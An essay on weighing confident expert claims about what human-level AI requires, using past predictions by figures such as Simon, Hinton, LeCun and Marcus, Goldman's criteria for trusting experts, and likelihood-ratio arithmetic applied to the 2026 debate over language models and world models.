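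The closest example of a claim about what AI requires came in a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to create a powerful AI without much computing power. Hanson gave more importance to computing power and to the knowledge a system contains. Garfinkel thinks progress since then fits Hanson's side better, because the best systems have needed huge amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky's prediction is still open, since someone could yet find a method that needs much less computing power.

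Garfinkel concludes that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He calls his own examples "cherry-picked" and says a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance he would find something in the post that needed correcting.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this method penalises people for having ideas, since someone who opens up a subject will make more public mistakes than someone who says little that is new. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still give his general outlook a lot of weight, because he recognised the importance of AI risk long before most people. Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities.

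Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, showed why the probabilities matter when deciding how to spend money. Suppose a donor wants to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone first, that work matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half of them, so the same work is worth over 5,000 times as much. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand and accepted that it might not be Yudkowsky's real estimate. Yudkowsky is worth reading for the reason Ngo gives, but Garfinkel's examples are a good reason not to adopt his numbers.

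### When a benchmark falls

Even a precise test may not settle what AI needed. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each one, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, then applies it to a new input. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose that in May 2025 one person said more of the same would never solve these puzzles, and another said it would. Both can now claim to have been right. The optimist can say that Astra is another large neural network, trained harder and given longer to work. The sceptic can say that "more of the same" meant larger models and more text, and that new training methods or the software around the model supplied what was missing.

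o3 already reasoned before answering when it scored 3.0%, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Either later models reasoned much better or something else changed. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI does not publish the full details of how it trains its models. People at OpenAI could know exactly what changed and still disagree about whether to call it new.

The two could have avoided this by writing down in advance what would count as the same method, such as a transformer trained by gradient descent, with at most 100 times o3's computing power and no puzzle-solving program written by hand. The high score would then have settled their bet, as long as OpenAI disclosed enough for them to check the terms. Without such terms, the score shows that anyone who said AI could not solve these puzzles was wrong, but leaves open who was right about the ingredient.

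### Why these cases give no error rate

Famous claims about AI are a biased sample, because people repeat the predictions that were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right and forget the thousands that were neither.

Suppose outsiders make 1,000 claims about AI and 300 of them are wrong. If people remember one in ten of the wrong claims but only one in a hundred of the right ones, they will remember 30 failures and 7 successes. Then 81% of the claims they remember are wrong, although only 30% of all the claims were. The same thing can happen with builders' claims, and nobody knows whether people remember builders' mistakes more or less often than outsiders'.

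The cases above therefore can't show how often either group is wrong, or which is wrong more often. Complete lists of predictions are better for that. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded all 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions as 31 hits (53%), 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its ten predictions from 2025 did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The people who made these predictions also graded them, and many of the predictions were about company deals rather than what AI requires. The 53% hit rate is almost the same as Kokotajlo's, but this means little because the two sets of questions were not equally hard.

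*2025 in AI predictions* includes many failed predictions that would never become famous. For example, one optimistic social-media user predicted that a model would score 75% on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score the list's author found was 37.2%. To compare builders with outsiders, someone would have to collect lists like this one and record what each person had built when they made the prediction.

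### Claims that held and claims that failed

The famous cases can still suggest what to look for.

| Who and when | Experience of building AI at the time | What they said AI needed, or already had | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Co-wrote leading AI programs | Already had roughly the right kind of program to do all human work within 20 years | Wrong by 1985 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | None | Needed a non-digital computer for chess and language | Wrong on chess by 1997 and later on language, but right that the programs of his time were weak |
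| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Had tried to design an AI, but not a language model | Needed a few deep insights and little computing power | Unresolved, though progress so far has used huge amounts of computing power |
| Hinton, 2016 | Decades with neural networks | Already had the method to outperform radiologists within five years | Wrong by 2021 about the profession |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Other language technology | Needed something besides text to learn meaning | Wrong on arithmetic in 2020; people still dispute the thesis about meaning |
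| Kokotajlo, 2021 | None | Already had most of what useful AI required | 19 of 35 predictions right by the end of 2024 |
| LeCun, 2022 | Decades with neural networks | Needed more than text to learn simple physical facts | Wrong on the table example by 2023; his 2024 examples about driving and housework still stand |
| Marcus, 2022 | Co-founded a machine-learning company | Needed symbol manipulation | Wrong about a wall by 2023; people still dispute the ingredient |

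Experience building AI systems does not separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones. Simon, Hinton and LeCun were all leading builders, but Simon and Hinton expected too much of AI, and LeCun underestimated what it could learn from text. Dreyfus, an outsider, underestimated digital computers but rightly doubted Simon's timetable.

The claims that proved correct mostly described systems that already existed or extended a measured trend by a few years. Dreyfus could observe that the chess programs of 1965 played badly, and Kokotajlo could see how quickly training runs were growing. The claims that failed generalized far beyond the evidence. Dreyfus generalized from a few programs to all digital computers, Bender and Koller from GPT-2 to any pure language model, and LeCun from the models of 2022 to every later one trained on text. Simon and Hinton overestimated AI through the same kind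 of generalization, from success at some tasks to success at a whole range of human work.

The cases also fit Carlini's observation that vague claims are harder to prove wrong. "Language models don't learn meaning" has outlasted "no pure language model can add three and five" because nobody has agreed on a test for whether a model has learned meaning, so the lack of a disproof is not evidence that the claim is true.

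These patterns come from a few cases whose results were already known, so they need testing on a complete list of predictions. If they hold up, they are a further reason to doubt the claim that predicting the next word can never lead to human-level reasoning, which is also an inference from present systems to all later ones.

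## How to weigh a confident claim

When two AI experts contradict each other in public, most readers can't settle the matter by studying the field themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a reader in this position can still have good reason to trust one expert more than the other. He thought it was sometimes possible, and listed five kinds of evidence that could help:

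1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who know the field think of each expert, including the degrees and jobs they have given them
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their past records of being right

### What a reader can find out about AI experts

Many arguments about AI rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge. A reader may not know, for example, whether a larger model would make the same mistake as a smaller one. Goldman suggests watching how opposing experts respond to each other. If one always has a reply to the other's evidence and the other never does, the first probably knows more about the question. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give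 them too.

A degree in machine learning or a job at an AI company shows that people in the field thought someone had mastered its methods. This credential is useful for weighing their claims about training AI systems, but much less so for claims about what human-level AI requires, since no university or employer knows the answer well enough to test anyone on it.

What an expert stands to gain is often easier to discover than anything else about them. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, both builders and critics have something to gain, so a reader can seldom just pick the side without a motive. Goldman also describes a less visible bias, in which a whole research community exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. Asking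 more people in that community won't correct it.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. A reader who can't answer a field's questions can still check an expert's past answers, because some questions become easy with time. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Likewise, a reader who could not have predicted an AI system's score on a test can look it up afterwards. Waiting doesn't help a reader check claims without an agreed test, such as "language models don't really understand".

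### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman's most useful argument concerns the second kind of evidence, agreement from other people. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even if he is usually right, because they would have agreed whether or not he was right this time. Even a colleague who repeats only 80% of what an expert says adds no evidence by agreeing, if the colleague is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one.

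A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if she was more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one. This can be the case if she ran a separate experiment, or if she examined the first expert's reasons and could have rejected them.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that he wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted all 17 million lines. Each acceptance made the proof more credible, because each program could have caught an error that another had missed.

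A critic who described herself as a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that accounts with large followings spread her claim, and that she repeated it after the organisations behind Lean and its main library had declared "full confidence" in the proof. The number of reposts was not evidence of a flaw unless the people reposting her claim had examined the code.

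Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group. Counting the people on each side of a claim about AI can therefore mislead readers, because engineers at rival companies read the same papers and move between companies, and many columnists quote the same few critics.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Goldman makes his argument with a standard rule of probability:

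posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener gave the claim before hearing the speaker. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the speaker's assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the speaker was equally likely to make the assertion in either case, so it is worthless as evidence.

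The ratios in this example are invented. A reader thinks a claim about AI has a 30% chance of being true. Then a builder asserts the claim, which this builder is twice as likely to do if it is true than if it is false. The reader may next hear from another builder who investigated independently, or from a colleague of the first builder who relies on the same sources. In a separate case, the reader hears only from a commentator.

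| What the reader hears | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| One builder | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| That builder, then an independent builder | 2, then 2 | 1.71 | 63% |
| That builder, then a colleague with the same sources | 2, then 1.2 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Only a commentator | 1.1 | 0.47 | 32% |

Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. If ten commentators had each looked into the question separately, and each one's claim had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together they would raise the reader's probability from 30% to 53%. If nine of them were only repeating the first, the probability would rise only to 32%.

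A speaker's interests also affect the ratio. Suppose the head of a company that sells language models has a 95% chance of saying they can reach human-level intelligence if they can, and a 90% chance of saying so if they can't. The ratio is only 1.06, even if this person knows the technology very well. Suppose the same person has a 10% chance of calling language models a dead end if they are one, and a 1% chance if they aren't. That statement would have a ratio of 10, because the speaker has little reason to make it unless it is true.

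### What a confident tone is worth

A speaker's certainty should move a listener only if the speaker has been right more often when certain. Suppose two people each make 100 predictions, calling half of them "certain" and half "likely". The first person is right about 45 of her 50 "certain" predictions and 30 of her 50 "likely" ones. She used "certain" for 60% of her true predictions (45 of 75) and 20% of her false ones (5 of 25), so her use of the word triples the odds that a prediction is true (a likelihood ratio of 3). The second person is right about 35 of the 50 predictions in each group. He used "certain" for half of his true predictions and half of his false ones, so a listener should give his predictions the same odds whichever word he uses.

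Few people who speak publicly about AI have a record that would allow this calculation. LeCun sounded as sure about the object on the moving table, where he was wrong, as he did about learning to drive, where he has been right so far. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". Those words show how strongly LeCun disagrees with Amodei, but not which of them is right.

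### Six steps

Goldman's evidence and the findings about experience and forecasting suggest a sequence of steps for examining a confident claim. The steps combine ideas from these sources, and nobody has tested whether people who follow them judge better.

1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. Work out what kind of experience each part needs, and whether the speaker has it.
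3. Look for scored predictions of the same kind. A good record on next year's benchmarks says little about the next thirty years.
4. Find out whether the people who agree reached their views independently, and what each of them would gain or lose by changing sides.
5. Ask what result would show that the speaker was wrong, and when it could arrive.
6. If the speaker gives an argument, judge it on its merits.

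The first step is often the most useful, because a speaker may have excellent evidence for one part of a claim and sound equally sure of the rest.

### Whether language models need a new approach

In late 2026, people were still disputing the claim that systems based on language models cannot reach human-level intelligence without a new approach. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Paris on 16 September that such systems are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. He prefers world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including as a result of their own actions.

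Gary Marcus holds a related view but favors a different addition, symbol manipulation. In an interview quoted in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that in late 2023 AI companies stopped relying on larger language models alone and began combining them with conventional programming. He said that everyone now does this but nobody wants to admit it.

Many researchers at the leading laboratories reject the claim, though executives have made the boldest public statements against it. According to Infobae, Amodei said in February that clever new methods "don't matter much" compared with computing power, data and the amount of training. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving.

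The claim that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence can mean at least three things. The narrowest version is that training on text alone cannot produce it. LeCun repeated this version in an interview that Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported at the end of November. A broader version is that no system built around a language model can get there, even with images, feedback and tools. The most specific is that AI needs a particular ingredient, such as world models or symbols. The narrowest version matters little for today's products, because developers train them on more than text.

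"New approach" is also ambiguous. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. Marcus could call this his hybrid approach, already in use. But that percentage doesn't show how much of the system's ability comes from the infrastructure. If surrounding a model with ordinary software counts as a new approach, Marcus and Amodei may disagree only about what to call the systems companies should build.

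LeCun has decades of experience with neural networks, Amodei led research on language models at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Marcus has studied how children learn language. This experience is relevant, but none of them has built a machine with human-level intelligence or seen anyone else do it. Wang has a different kind of experience, from founding a company that prepares training data.

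LeCun and Marcus have each made at least one confident prediction about language models that failed. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Readers can check the first prediction in January 2027 and the second in January 2028. LeCun's claim has no deadline, so there is no date when readers could consider it confirmed, though one successful system could refute it at any time.

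LeCun and Marcus came to doubt language models through different research, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if one had adopted the other's view. But it supports only the claim that the models lack something, because the two disagree about what is missing. The heads of AI companies are less independent of one another because they rely on similar measurements of how models improve with size.

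Both sides also have money at stake. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems around reasoning, planning and world models, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He held his view long before he founded the company, so the money can't be why he formed it, but changing his mind now would be expensive. It would also be expensive for Amodei and Wang to announce that language models were a dead end.

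### What the Riemann proof can show

Elon Musk said the Riemann proof meant that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since there was still no "level-5" car (one that can drive itself anywhere) and no robot that could do what an eight-year-old can (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

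His examples answer Musk well because they show that present systems lack some ordinary abilities. They are weaker evidence for the claim about language models. Self-driving cars and robots also use other methods, including learning from video, and those methods have not produced a level-5 car either. Even if language models could reach human-level intelligence by 2035, we would not expect such a car in 2026.

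The proof is also weaker evidence against LeCun than it may seem. On 12 October, more than five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, LeCun said in Seoul that language models do very well at tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics (ifeng, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He thinks most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. The proof is therefore compatible with his theory.

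The proof did surprise other people. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that, only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. So people who expected slow progress in mathematics should change their minds, and they have some reason to reconsider how quickly AI might improve elsewhere.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus writes that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months, and argues that artificial general intelligence would not have needed this guidance. Singal reports that Alpöge gave Claude more credit than he took himself. Marcus's argument is a good reason to deny that Claude had human-level intelligence in November 2026, but it doesn't show that a later system would need a new approach to work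 without a guide.

Much now depends on whether skill at tasks a program can mark will carry over to tasks it can't. A developer can have a model attempt millions of proofs, use Lean to mark them and train the model on the results, but no program can reliably mark millions of wedding plans. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people "can definitely test". *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might have "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or how often the system failed, information that would help outsiders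 decide between the two.

### LeCun's arguments on their merits

LeCun often argues that text contains too little data. In February 2026 he said that the public text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of visual data a child receives in four years. He concluded, "So we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text" (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes the speech). In his 2024 version of the argument, the child received about 50 times as much data as the model. By his newer figures the two receive about the same amount, so a shortage of bytes can no longer explain why text falls short. He needs to show that pictures and movement teach something words can't, and byte counts aren't evidence for that.

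In the same speech he argued that a system that acts must predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models cannot do this. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is too strong as he stated it. Chatbots can predict what happens to a vase on a moving trolley, and a programming assistant can run its code and correct a wrong guess. His second claim is more plausible for continuous movement, such as steering a car or folding a shirt, where small errors matter immediately and the situation is hard to describe in words.

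*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes an experimental study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October. They claim that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other teams confirm this, it will be good evidence that LeCun's approach is more efficient. But showing that one method does something better doesn't show that another can never do it.

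LeCun's arguments give some support to the narrow claim about text, and they make a reasonable case that language models are an inefficient way to learn physical skills. They don't show that every system built around a language model will fall short. The opposing argument has a similar gap, because steady improvement in mathematics and programming doesn't show that the same methods will produce every other human ability.

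The speakers' testimony does little to fill these gaps. For example, a reader who starts at 50% on the broader claim that something is missing might give LeCun a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and Marcus 1.2, and count the laboratory leaders as a single source with a ratio of 1.5 against it. The odds become 1 × 1.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2, or a probability of 55%. If this reader also thinks there is a 40% chance that world models are the missing ingredient, supposing something is missing, the claim that AI needs world models has a probability of 22%. This more specific claim cannot be more probable than the broader one, although LeCun makes both with the same certainty.

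As with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a test would settle this only if both sides accepted its terms in advance. For example, they could agree to test whether a system whose main component is a language model can learn an unfamiliar household task from 20 hours of practice. They would also have to decide whether adding a component that predicts video makes the system a world model.

### Judging speakers instead of arguments

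This method could encourage people to dismiss a good argument because an unknown person made it, or accept a poor one because a Turing Award winner made it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to decide whom to believe: assessing the issue itself and assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it. Goldman and the philosophers who followed him chose the second because most novices can't do the first well.

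Readers need to assess the speaker only to the extent that they can't assess the evidence. Before anyone had checked Alpöge's proof, his training and his job were relevant to judging whether it was correct. Once several programs had accepted every step, his background hardly mattered. The critic who claimed to have found a flaw could also have been right without a degree in mathematics, and the way to find out was to check the code.

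Readers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has followed LeCun's argument about data and found it weak should not then consider his conclusion more likely just because he is an expert who believes it, unless he may have reasons he hasn't published. People with access to unreleased models are more likely to have such reasons.

### Likelihood ratios as guesses

Nobody has measured how much more often LeCun or Amodei asserts true claims about the future of AI than false ones, so any ratio for them is a guess. Writing the guess down still lets a reader see how much depends on it. If the builder in the first example has a ratio between 1.2 and 4, the reader's probability rises from 30% to between 34% and 63%, and nothing in that range justifies near-certainty.

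By the same rule, a listener should go from 30% to 90% on one person's word only if that person is 21 times as likely to assert the claim when it is true as when it is false. A speaker who asserted every true claim of this kind would have to assert fewer than one in twenty of the false ones. No one has shown such reliability about what human-level AI requires, so a listener who is 90% sure only because an expert said so has trusted the expert too much or was fairly sure already.

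For short-term predictions, a speaker's track record can replace a guess about their reliability. If 30% of all claims of some type come true, but 60% of one speaker's do, the odds that a claim comes true rise from 0.43 to 1.5 when that speaker makes it, a factor of 3.5. This calculation requires a complete list of the speaker's claims and a fair comparison group, and it applies only to new claims of the same type.
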